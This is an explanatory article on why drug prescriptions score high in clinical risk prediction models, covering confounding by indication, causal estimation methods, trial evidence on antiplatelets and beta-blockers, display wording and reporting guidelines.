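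$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i\bigl(D_i-\hat m(W_i)\bigr)\bigl(Y_i-\hat g(W_i)\bigr)}{\sum_i\bigl(D_i-\hat m(W_i)\bigr)^2}$$

where D is the treatment, Y is the outcome, W is the set of confounders, and m̂ and ĝ are the two models' predictions. For advertising, the method correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85).

In the simulation, discounts slightly increased renewals, but double machine learning estimated that they greatly reduced them, even after adjusting for every other recorded input. This happened because sales staff gave larger discounts to customers who seemed to need the product less, and the data did not include how much each customer needed it. Unrecorded severity of illness causes the same problem when estimating a drug's effect.

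In the invented antiplatelet cohort, the drug's estimated effect depends on which diagnoses the analyst has:

| Vascular diagnoses recorded | Estimated effect on risk |
|---|---|
| None | +5.6 points |
| Heart attack and stroke only | +3.1 points |
| All | −1.7 points |

In the tutorial, adjusting for a consequence also hid an effect, because much of the credit for sales calls went to the customer interactions they led to.

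When an analyst can't tell whether a variable is a confounder or a consequence, Dillon and colleagues generally consider it safer to adjust for it. Leaving out a confounder tends to create false effects, while adjusting for a consequence tends to hide real ones. Their preference may be reasonable for marketing, but in drug safety, missing a real harm can be worse than reporting a false one. The analyst could report the results with and without the variable.

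Results can also depend on arbitrary choices. In the intensive-care records from *Indication bias*, fast arrival was linked to more sepsis when "fast" meant within 3 hours, but to slightly less when it meant within 24 hours. The tutorial's explanation is that staff rush the sickest patients, while those who wait longest may have problems that were harder to spot. This is more plausible than a treatment effect that reverses, although such a reversal is possible in principle.

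### Which recorded illnesses matter most?

ConfoundingSHAP applies the Shapley calculation to the bias in a treatment comparison. For a set of recorded characteristics S, it compares treated and untreated people who are alike on S, then subtracts the effect estimated after adjusting for everything in the record:

$$b(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta_S(X_S)\bigr]-\bar\tau$$

Here δ_S is the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people with the same values of S, and τ̄ is the average effect after full adjustment. A characteristic's score is its Shapley value, which here is the average amount of bias it removes.

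In the antiplatelet cohort, users' risk is 5.6 points higher than non-users', but giving everyone the drug would lower the average risk by 1.0 point. The bias is therefore 6.6 points. Adding heart attacks and strokes first removes 2.1 points, while adding them after the other vascular diagnoses removes 4.5, so their score is the average, 3.3. Those other diagnoses, stents and narrowed leg arteries, also score 3.3. Either set of codes on its own removes less than a third of the bias, so an analyst who tried only one might wrongly conclude that vascular disease wasn't the main reason for the drug's score.

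Brockschmidt and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 17 characteristics, five of them confounders. Those five scored highest across ten runs. In data from a randomised trial of HIV drugs, the scores were close to zero, as they should be when chance decides who gets which treatment.

The researchers also applied it to intensive-care patients, some of whom had a catheter placed in the right side of the heart. The main confounders included a score for how ill each patient was, while patient ID numbers, which they had added as a check, scored close to zero. These results are plausible, but nobody knows the correct ranking for those records.

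A characteristic with a low score isn't always safe to leave out. It may increase the bias in some combinations and reduce it in others, so its average is near zero. The total can also be misleading, because opposing biases may largely cancel out. This could happen if vascular disease makes antiplatelet users look high-risk but doctors avoid prescribing the drug to frail patients.

### Comparing people who have just started treatment

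Most risk models mix people who started a drug last week with people who have taken it for ten years. Anyone who had a fatal heart attack soon after starting is missing from the long-term users, so a drug that causes early harm can look safe. Her, Rouette and colleagues (2024) give the example of hormone replacement therapy in *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology*. Observational studies suggested that it protected women's hearts, but the randomised Women's Health Initiative found more cardiovascular events among women who started it. One commonly cited reason for the difference is that the observational studies compared periods of use and non-use instead of following women from their first prescription.

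A new-user design follows people from their first prescription. It includes only people who had not taken the drug for some period beforehand, often a year, and adjusts for characteristics measured before treatment. An active-comparator design adds a second group who have just started another drug for the same condition. Because both groups have a reason for treatment, comparing them usually removes much of the confounding by indication.

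Comparing a drug with another used for similar symptoms can help explain an apparent harm. *Overcoming time-varying confounding in self-controlled case series with active comparators* discusses research on heart attacks and proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. The researchers compared different periods in each person's life, then divided the result for these drugs by the result for H2 blockers, an older type of acid-reducing drug. The apparent effect on heart attacks disappeared, possibly because doctors had prescribed both kinds of drug for chest pain that came from the heart. But this method would also have hidden a real harm if both kinds of drug caused heart attacks to the same extent.

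A comparison can also be too imprecise to settle the question. *An Application of the Causal Roadmap in Two Safety Monitoring Case Studies* (Williamson, Wyss and colleagues, 2023) compared 7,767 people with osteoarthritis who started anti-inflammatory painkillers with 13,576 who started opioids. Within six months, sudden kidney injury was 2.4 percentage points more common in the anti-inflammatory group. The researchers then adjusted for differences between the groups, using 91 characteristics they had chosen and 14,938 other features of the records.

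After adjustment, the difference fell from 2.4 points to 0.5, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.7 to 3.8. That interval includes both zero and 2.4, so the result doesn't show that confounding explained the original difference, or that the painkillers are safe for the kidneys.

Antiplatelets have no ideal comparator in a model of heart attack and stroke. An analyst could compare aspirin with clopidogrel, another antiplatelet, but doctors may choose clopidogrel for patients who have had a stroke or can't tolerate aspirin. Even a fair comparison would show only which of the two drugs is better, not whether antiplatelets raise the risk. For such cases, Her and colleagues describe using a comparator drug when neither the drug nor the condition it treats is related to the outcome. Eye drops for dry eyes might work here. People who use them also visit doctors and collect prescriptions,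 but they don't necessarily have vascular disease, so confounding by indication would remain.

### Outcomes the drug can't affect

Antiplatelets should not cause or prevent cataracts. If their users have 1.3 times as many cataract operations as non-users of the same age and sex (an invented figure), something else must differ between the groups. The users may see doctors more often, or more of them may have diabetes, which contributes to both cataracts and vascular disease.

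Finding no difference is less informative, because a negative control can reveal a suspected bias only if that bias affects it too. A past heart attack raises the risk of another one but doesn't cause cataracts, so the cataract test could show no difference even if past heart attacks explained the drug's whole score.

An analyst can also test a drug that should not affect heart attacks or strokes. Doctors often prescribe stomach-protecting tablets alongside antiplatelets, so if those tablets score almost as high, the antiplatelet code may mainly indicate the kind of patient who takes antiplatelets. But any real harm from the antiplatelets would also raise the tablets' score, because many patients take both. A drug that similar patients take without antiplatelets would be a better control.

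The analyst can also test the comparison on a known effect. For example, aspirin increases the risk of bleeding by about half. If the comparison doesn't show more bleeding among aspirin users, it could miss other harms too. One possible reason is that doctors avoid giving aspirin to people who are likely to bleed.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

In 2017 Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed the E-value, a simple measure of how much hidden confounding it would take to explain away a result. Suppose a hidden condition multiplies the risk of the outcome by a, and is b times as common among people who take the drug as among people who don't. The largest risk ratio it could create on its own is

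$$\frac{a\,b}{a+b-1}$$

Setting a and b equal, and solving for the value that would produce the observed risk ratio, gives

$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

In the invented beta-blocker cohort, heart failure was 2.73 times as common in users as in non-users. The E-value is 2.73 + √(2.73 × 1.73), or 4.9, so a hidden condition could explain the whole association if it multiplied the risk of heart failure by 4.9 and was 4.9 times as common among users.

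Coronary disease explained the whole association in this cohort. It multiplied the risk of heart failure by only 4, but it was 10.6 times as common among users. The formula above gives a maximum risk ratio of 3.1 for those two figures, which is more than enough to explain the association. An E-value assumes that both links are equally strong, but a stronger link on one side can make up for a weaker one on the other.

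A high E-value doesn't show that a drug is harmful, because the reason for a prescription is often very strongly linked to the drug. It also doesn't account for reverse causation, coding errors or chance, although the analyst can allow for chance by also calculating it for the end of the confidence interval closest to 1. Like the calculation by Psaty and colleagues, the E-value is more useful for comparing two drugs with the same indication.

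Williamson and colleagues did a similar calculation for their painkiller study, using differences in risk instead of ratios. A hidden bias of 2.7 percentage points would have been enough to change their finding of no clear difference. A bias of that size is plausible, because adjusting for recorded differences had moved the estimate by 1.9 points.

### Imitating a trial

To emulate a target trial, an analyst first writes the protocol for a randomised trial that would answer the question. The protocol specifies who can take part, which treatments they receive, when follow-up starts and what counts as an outcome. The analyst then follows it as closely as existing records allow, and adjusts for the reasons doctors chose one treatment over the other.

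In *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry*, Matthews, Dahabreh and colleagues (2024) did this for beta-blockers after a heart attack. They finished their analysis before they knew the results of REDUCE-AMI, a real trial of the same question, so they could not adjust their methods to match them. They used Swedish records of 10,926 patients with a normal ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. Of these patients, 9,728 received a beta-blocker prescription within 30 days and 1,198 did not.

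| Analysis | Hazard ratio for death or another heart attack | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation, up to four years | 0.69 | 0.51 to 0.99 |
| Emulation, up to five years | 0.78 | 0.59 to 1.12 |
| REDUCE-AMI trial | 0.96 | 0.79 to 1.16 |

The trial result comes from *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction with preserved or mildly reduced ejection fraction* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026). It is compatible with the five-year emulation, since both intervals include the value for no effect. But someone who had seen only the four-year figure might have concluded that beta-blockers prevented almost a third of these events. The untreated group had only 88 events in five years, so chance could have had a large effect on the estimates.

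Confounding may also have made the drug look better here. The untreated patients were older on average (67 versus 64) and more likely to have had an earlier heart attack (6.7 versus 4.0 percent). The researchers adjusted for these differences, but others may have remained. In the general population, a beta-blocker prescription is often a sign of heart disease. Nearly all heart attack survivors get one, so a missing prescription in that group may mean the patient was too old or ill for the drug. The same code could therefore score high in a model of the general population and low in a model of heart attack survivors.

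### Can a large model do the adjusting?

*Targeted-BEHRT* (Rao, Mamouei and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a model that reads long health records could adjust for confounding better than simpler methods. The test question was whether blood-pressure drugs affect the risk of cancer, which trials had largely answered. The data covered 516,365 British patients who had started one of five types of drug.

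For each patient, the model's input was the record up to a random point between 6 and 12 months before the first prescription. The model estimated which of two drug types the patient would get, and the risk of cancer within five years on each type. A "doubly robust" statistical correction then combined these estimates into a risk ratio. The ratio can still be right if only the prescribing estimates or only the cancer risk estimates are right, provided the record contains all the confounders.

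The researchers first tested Targeted-BEHRT with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true risk ratios. They made sex or a group of heart and metabolic diseases a confounder, then hid that information from the models. Targeted-BEHRT's estimates came closest to the true ratios, presumably because it could infer some of the hidden information from other entries. It also performed better than the other neural networks when the researchers used as little as 2.5 percent of the data.

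They then compared ACE inhibitors with each of the other four drug types, using real cancers as the outcome. The raw ratios in the table are calculated from the cancer counts in the paper.

| ACE inhibitors compared with | Raw risk ratio | Did the adjusted interval include no effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-blockers | 1.12 | Yes |
| Calcium-channel blockers | 0.92 | No |
| Diuretics | 1.19 | Yes |
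| Angiotensin receptor blockers | 0.95 | Yes |

Three of the four results agreed with the trials. For calcium-channel blockers, the researchers note that the trial evidence on cancer is conflicting, so the result could be a real difference, but they can't rule out remaining confounding.

This was also a fairly easy test, because doctors prescribe all five types for high blood pressure and the raw ratios were already close to 1. Comparing people who take a drug with people who take nothing would be much harder.

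### What trials show about antiplatelets

Researchers have tested antiplatelets in many randomised trials, so an analyst does not need to rely on emulation. In people with vascular disease, antiplatelets reduce heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by about a quarter, according to *ASCEND*, the design paper for a trial of aspirin in people with diabetes. Earlier trials in people without vascular disease found a 12 percent reduction in vascular events and about 50 percent more bleeding.

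The benefit is also small in more recent summaries. *Antithrombotic Therapy in Primary and Secondary Prevention of Coronary Artery Disease*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 13 aspirin trials with 164,225 participants. Cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes were 11 percent less frequent with aspirin, and doctors would need to treat 241 people to prevent one event. Major bleeding was more common with aspirin.

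These results rule out harm from the drug as the main reason antiplatelets score high in a model of heart attack and stroke. If antiplatelets reduce these events overall, a score that links them to more events must mainly reflect which patients take them or how clinics record their care.

If a model predicts only bleeding strokes, though, part of a high score for aspirin could reflect real harm. *Aspirin for primary prevention of stroke in individuals without cardiovascular disease* (Judge, Ruttledge and colleagues, 2019) pooled 11 trials with 157,054 participants and found that aspirin increased strokes caused by bleeding. It did not clearly reduce non-fatal strokes (odds ratio 0.94, 95 percent confidence interval 0.85 to 1.04).

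### Beta-blockers, by indication

An analyst studying beta-blockers first needs to separate the reasons for prescribing them. Doctors prescribe them for heart failure, angina, fast heart rhythms and high blood pressure, and after heart attacks. Recent trials suggest that the drug's benefit depends on the patient's ejection fraction, which may be missing from coded records even when these diagnoses are present.

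| Patients | Evidence | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, ejection fraction 40–49% | Four trials, 1,885 patients | 0.75 (0.58 to 0.97) |
| Heart attack, ejection fraction 50% or more | Five trials, 17,801 patients | 0.97 (0.87 to 1.07) |
| Stopping the drug at least a year after a heart attack, ejection fraction 40% or more | One trial, 2,540 patients | 0.80 (0.57 to 1.13) for stopping |

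All three ratios are for death, another heart attack or heart failure, although the trial of stopping treatment counted heart failure only if it led to a hospital stay. The pooled results come from *β blockers after myocardial infarction with mildly reduced ejection fraction* (2025) and *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (2025). The trial of stopping treatment, *Discontinuation of Beta-Blocker Therapy after Myocardial Infarction* (2026), was designed to check that stopping was not much worse than continuing, so it doesn't show that stopping is better.

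Two of the 2025 trials had seemed to disagree. *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure* reports that in BETAMI-DANBLOCK, 14.2 percent of patients on beta-blockers had a major event, compared with 16.3 percent of the others. The larger REBOOT trial found no benefit. *Treatment Effect of Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* suggests that BETAMI-DANBLOCK included more patients with a mildly reduced ejection fraction, and that fewer of its patients were taking other protective drugs. The pooled results fit the first explanation. BETAMI-DANBLOCK also counted more kinds of event, so the two results were not directly comparable.

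Beta-blockers have a well-established benefit for heart failure patients with a reduced ejection fraction. The 2026 European guidelines give them the strongest recommendation for patients with symptoms and an ejection fraction of up to 49 percent, according to *Focused Update on Randomized Trials in Acute Coronary Syndromes*.

These trials are also relevant to models that predict heart failure. Among heart attack patients with a normal ejection fraction, 75 of those assigned to beta-blockers developed heart failure, compared with 87 of those assigned to none (hazard ratio 0.87, interval 0.64 to 1.19). If a model predicted two or three times as much risk for beta-blocker users as for non-users in a similar population, harm from the drug could not explain most of that difference.

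The evidence is less direct for people who take a beta-blocker only for high blood pressure, because the heart attack trials excluded patients with another reason to take one. Matthews and colleagues note that guidelines recommend other drugs first for blood pressure. Jernberg (2026), in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, suggests that beta-blockers may benefit heart attack patients whose blood pressure isn't controlled by those other drugs, but gives no trial figures for this group. When beta-blockers are prescribed for blood pressure, an analyst would do better to compare their new users with new users of another blood-pressure drug, and to separate patients with angina or other heart disease, as Psaty and colleagues did in Seattle.

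## What should clinicians and developers do when a drug scores high?

An analyst can spend weeks finding out why a drug code scores high, but a doctor who sees the score during an appointment has only a few minutes. However, the doctor may be able to learn the reason for the prescription from the patient or the notes.

A 66-year-old man in the invented health service takes a beta-blocker and has no coronary diagnosis in his record. This is the version in which clinics code only half of the coronary diagnoses and beta-blockers cut the risk of heart failure by a quarter. The model gives him a 10.9 percent risk of heart failure, compared with 5.6 percent for someone with the same record but no beta-blocker. The display therefore lists the drug as the main contributor to his risk.

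### Four questions about the prescription

The doctor should first ask why the patient started the drug. Of the 1,100 people with the same record, 700 have uncoded coronary disease and a 15 percent risk. The other 400 take a beta-blocker for something else, such as migraine or a tremor, and have a 3.75 percent risk. The model's 10.9 percent is the average risk across both groups, so a doctor who learns the reason can make a better estimate than the model.

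The next question is when he started the drug. A ten-year-old prescription for angina points to long-standing heart disease. If another doctor prescribed it last month for palpitations, undiagnosed heart failure could be causing them, which is a good reason to examine his heart now.

The doctor should then check whether the reason is in his record. If he has angina but no code for it, adding the code raises his predicted risk to 15 percent, which is correct for him. If another hospital has already diagnosed heart failure, a prediction of new heart failure doesn't apply to him.

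Finally, has anything changed since? He may have stopped taking the tablets while the repeat prescriptions continued, or his symptoms may have become worse.

A drug's high score is a reason to review the condition it was prescribed for, but not to stop the drug. If he has coronary disease and stops, his actual risk will rise from 15 to 20 percent, while his predicted risk will fall from 10.9 to 5.6 percent once the code leaves his record. Stopping a beta-blocker suddenly can also bring on angina or a heart attack in people with coronary disease. A doctor may still have a good reason to stop the drug, such as a very slow pulse.

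### Wording the display

Carriero and colleagues point out that patients with a high predicted risk will want to know why it is high and what they can do about it. Both are causal questions, and it is easy to mistake a list of scores for the answer.

| Misleading wording | Better wording |
|---|---|
| Your beta-blocker adds 5.3 points to your risk | The model predicts a higher risk for people who take a beta-blocker, often because of the condition it treats |
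| Risk factors you can change: smoking, beta-blocker | Treatments used in this estimate: beta-blocker |
| Protective factor: statin | The model predicts a lower risk for people who take a statin |
| Your risk without the beta-blocker: 5.6% | This tool can't estimate the effect of stopping a treatment |

Developers should also avoid letting users switch a drug off to see a new risk, as users can with PREDICT. Doctors still need to correct wrong entries, so the form could ask whether the patient currently takes the drug and show a risk only after the doctor confirms the answer.

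Clinicians in experiments have not been good at using explanations to spot a flawed model. CHAI is fairly optimistic, however, that clinicians can decide for themselves how useful explanations are once they understand the difference between what drives a prediction and what causes a disease.

### Do explanations help clinicians notice a flawed model?

The best-known experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023), recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease was the cause.

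Two of the nine cases came without any AI predictions and served as a baseline, on which the clinicians were right about 73 percent of the time. Six others came with predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see explanations as well. These were heatmaps of where the model was "looking" in the X-ray, as the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes them. Healthcare Dive, a news site, gives the results:

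| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from baseline |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.0 points |

The 2.3-point improvement from adding heatmaps to the biased model was not statistically significant. Some heatmaps showed the problem by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan. The participants were not radiologists, who might have done better.

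Newer studies have also found little benefit from adding explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only 8 of 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without help from the model, then with its prediction, then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the prediction, but the rise to 88.5 percent with the heatmap was not significant. Some of the first gain may have come from rereading the same scans.

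Another of the eight studies randomly assigned 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation. Participants preferred counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change for the model to give a different answer, and rated them highest for understanding, trust and satisfaction. They were not experts, so the result may not apply to clinicians. Counterfactual explanations can also mislead when the input is a drug code. For this patient, one would be "without the beta-blocker, the predicted risk would be 5.6 percent", and he could easily take this to mean that stopping the drug would lower his risk.

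*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found that advice with explanations made diagnoses more accurate. But the researchers showed participants only correct advice, so the experiment couldn't test whether explanations help people notice wrong advice.

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025) offers some evidence that seeing the explanation for an AI's wrong answer can move people who are also wrong towards the correct one. The participants were lay people reading radiology reports, so clinicians might respond differently.

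Clinical experience may not offer much protection against incorrect AI feedback. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) gave radiographers and students both correct and incorrect AI feedback, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. But the participants viewed the images on their own devices, and some of the radiographers may have qualified only recently.

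None of these experiments tested scores for drug codes, which may be harder to question than a heatmap. CHAI shows a brain scan that a model correctly classified as cancerous by using the patient's eyeball instead of the tumour. That mistake is obvious to anyone who sees the explanation. A misleading score for a beta-blocker is much harder to spot, so developers shouldn't rely on clinicians to notice it.

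### Keep the drug code, replace it or remove it?

A developer can keep the drug code and label it as a marker, replace it with the recorded indication, or remove it. A fourth choice is to build a model for prediction under interventions, but that means answering a different question and takes much more work. The table compares the first three choices in the man's health service, where 725 of the 10,000 patients develop heart failure.

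| Inputs | The man's predicted risk | Patients with a predicted risk above 10% | Of these, develop heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the diagnoses, and the drug | 10.9% | 2,100 | 285 |
| Half the diagnoses only | 6.2% | 1,000 | 165 |
| Every diagnosis, no drug | 16.5% with coronary disease, 4.9% without | 2,000 | 330 |

Replacing the drug with the indication works best if the developer can recover the missing diagnoses, for example by searching doctors' notes. If the developer relies on the existing codes, replacing the drug has the same effect as removing it. A screening programme with a 10 percent threshold would then miss 120 future heart failure patients whom the drug code would have identified.

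Rao and colleagues found a similar advantage in real records when they added drugs to the diagnoses in their heart failure model. The model improved on both the area under the curve and a measure that depends more on how many of the flagged patients develop the disease.

That result supports keeping drug information as a whole, but it doesn't show how much any single drug contributes. Prescriptions were also the most common type of entry in these records, so some of the gain may have come from how often patients received them. A developer can retrain the model without one drug to measure how much performance drops, but another code may then rank misleadingly high in its place.

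Removal is still the right choice for some codes. An antibiotic that doctors give because they suspect sepsis should not be an input to a model meant to warn them of sepsis. It may also be better to remove a drug code if prescribing habits differ widely between the hospitals that will use the model.

### Do causal predictors work better in new hospitals?

Some researchers argue that models should use only causes of the outcome, because a causal mechanism should stay the same when other things change. A disease that damages the heart in Boston also damages it in Birmingham, while prescribing habits may differ. The theory behind this argument offers a guarantee:

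$$\sup_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\bigl[\ell(Y,f_{\text{causal}}(X))\bigr]=\min_{f}\;\sup_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\bigl[\ell(Y,f(X))\bigr]$$

Here ℓ is the prediction error, and Q is any population in which the inputs may have changed but the mechanism that produces the outcome has not. If the data include all the direct causes, the causal model has the smallest possible worst-case error across these populations. Another model may still do better in populations that have changed less.

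Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested the idea on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they identified the inputs that almost certainly cause the outcome and a wider set that arguably do. They then trained many kinds of model on each set and tested each model on people like those in the training data and on a different group.

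Models that used every input were more accurate than models limited to causal inputs in all 16 tasks, in both the original and the new groups, and they lost no more accuracy when moved to a new group. Models with the wider set of causal inputs did better than those with the narrow set. Algorithms that search for stable relationships generally did no better than ordinary models with causal inputs.

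The narrow sets were sometimes tiny. For predicting deaths in hospital, the researchers counted only 5 of 7,491 inputs as definite causes, so that set's poor result is unsurprising. But the wider set had 1,445 inputs and still did worse than the full set.

Adding consequences of the outcome also improved predictions in new groups. In the diabetes task, these included high blood pressure and heart disease, which diabetes can cause. They were available because the task was to identify people who already had a diagnosis. A model that predicts future diabetes would have fewer such consequences to use.

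The study is good evidence against removing a drug code just because the drug doesn't cause the outcome. It doesn't show that every drug code will work well elsewhere. Nastl and Hardt measured the share of correct classifications, but a doctor also needs accurate risks, so that about 15 percent of patients given a 15 percent risk have the outcome. Their simulations also showed that causal inputs can predict better if the new population is different enough.

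A drug code that predicts risk accurately at one hospital may not do so at another. In the example of the three invented hospitals, a drug-only model trained at hospital A would predict a 16.7 percent risk of heart failure for beta-blocker users. At hospital C, where doctors prescribe the drug more freely, users' actual risk is 10.5 percent. A developer should check predictions separately for users and non-users at each new hospital, and adjust the model if the predictions are wrong.

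*Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a model fails if its key explanations depend mostly on predictors without a plausible mechanism. This would catch an X-ray model that relies on a hospital tag, but it is harder to apply to drugs. A beta-blocker's link to coronary disease explains why it would predict heart failure, even though the drug doesn't cause heart failure. If that link counts as a plausible mechanism, the rule allows a confounded drug. Otherwise, it could reject a useful model.

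Sedative use was among the top predictors in a model of *E. coli* infection in intensive care. Sedatives may only mark patients who are very ill or on a ventilator, which would make the code useful for prediction without showing that sedatives cause infections.

### Estimating the risk with and without the drug

None of the first three choices gives the man's risk without treatment. A model without the drug code is still trained on people whose heart failure the drug prevented. Patients with a coded coronary diagnosis would have a 20 percent risk if none of them took a beta-blocker, but the model predicts 16.5 percent because 70 percent of them do take one.

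Prediction under interventions estimates the risk a patient would have under each treatment option. Van Geloven and colleagues note that these risks are more informative than the difference between them. For instance, a patient whose risk is already very low without treatment may not need the drug even if it works.

One way to calculate these risks is

$$P(Y^{a}=1\mid X=x)=\sum_{l}P(Y=1\mid A=a,X=x,L=l)\,P(L=l\mid X=x)$$

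where Yᵃ is the outcome under treatment option a, A is the treatment the patient actually received, X is the information available to the doctor, and L is the set of confounders. The confounders have to be in the development data, but the finished tool doesn't need them as inputs.

Suppose researchers read the notes of all 10,000 patients and find every coronary diagnosis, while the finished tool will have only the coded ones. Of the 9,000 people without a code, 11.1 percent have coronary disease. For a patient in this group whose doctor is considering a beta-blocker for the first time, the two risks are

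$$\begin{aligned}\text{without the drug: }&0.111\times20+0.889\times5=6.7\text{ percent}\\ \text{with the drug: }&0.111\times15+0.889\times3.75=5.0\text{ percent}\end{aligned}$$

| Method | Risk without the drug | Risk with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the drug code in an ordinary model | 5.6% | 10.9% |
| Remove the drug code | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Prediction under interventions | 6.7% | 5.0% |

Only the last method shows that the drug lowers the risk. But these figures don't apply to the man, because people who already have a prescription are much more likely to have coronary disease. Among the 1,100 people with his record, the risk is 10.9 percent while they take the drug and would be 14.5 percent if they stopped. A model for starting a drug can therefore be wrong for patients deciding whether to stop it.

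Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that developers take these steps:

1. Choose a target population in which every patient could receive any of the options.
2. Start follow-up at the moment of the treatment decision, and use only predictors measured before it.
3. State whether an option means starting a drug or continuing to take it for the whole period.
4. Record why patients received each treatment, and when they started and stopped.
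5. Adjust for confounding, including confounders that change over time.
6. State the assumptions, especially that the data include every important confounder, and explain why they are reasonable.

The last step is often the hardest, since records may not show how ill a patient looked to the doctor. Randomised trials avoid this problem because they assign treatment at random, so ordinary prediction methods can estimate the risk under each option. But trials often exclude many patients seen in practice and may be too small for individual predictions. If participants stop taking the drug, estimating the risk of continued treatment requires causal methods even in a trial.

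Data on treated patients alone aren't enough, as with the models for extracorporeal membrane oxygenation. Van Geloven and colleagues note the same limitation in EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, because everyone in its development data had an operation.

This extra work is unnecessary for many purposes. A hospital that wants to know how many heart failure patients to expect next year needs their risk under usual care, and a beta-blocker code can help predict it. A tool that advises doctors on whether to prescribe beta-blockers needs the patient's risk with and without the drug.

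### What the guidelines ask

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a checklist of 27 main items for reporting prediction models. Under it, researchers should report the model's intended purpose and users, and how and when they measured each predictor. They should also report which treatments patients received and, if relevant, how they handled those treatments.

A useful answer for the invented model would be: "At the index date, 18 percent of patients were taking a beta-blocker. We used beta-blocker use at that date as an input and ignored changes in treatment during follow-up. The predictions are risks under usual care and don't estimate the effect of starting or stopping a beta-blocker."

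No item on the checklist requires attribution scores or any other post-hoc explanation. Item 12e covers measures of model performance and item 14 covers fairness, although Zhang and colleagues cite both as requiring transparent explanation. Collins and colleagues describe the checklist as a minimum, so developers can still report explanations. Those who do should name the method, say how it handles correlated inputs, and warn readers that a drug's score is not an estimate of its effect.

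*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging a model's quality and risk of bias. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed the model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Two of the questions can help identify leakage: did the researchers assess the predictors without knowing the outcome, and would each predictor be available when someone uses the model?

None of the 34 questions specifically mentions treatments or explanations. A beta-blocker recorded years before the index date would pass both leakage questions, even if its high score came entirely from coronary disease. In this tool, a low risk of bias means the reported accuracy is trustworthy, not that the model can guide treatment. Reviewers can question the model's use for treatment separately, because Moons and colleagues also ask whether a model suits its intended use.

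Van Geloven and colleagues want both guidelines to go further. They propose that developers specify the treatment conditions under which the predictions hold, such as usual care or never starting a statin, and tell users what those conditions are.
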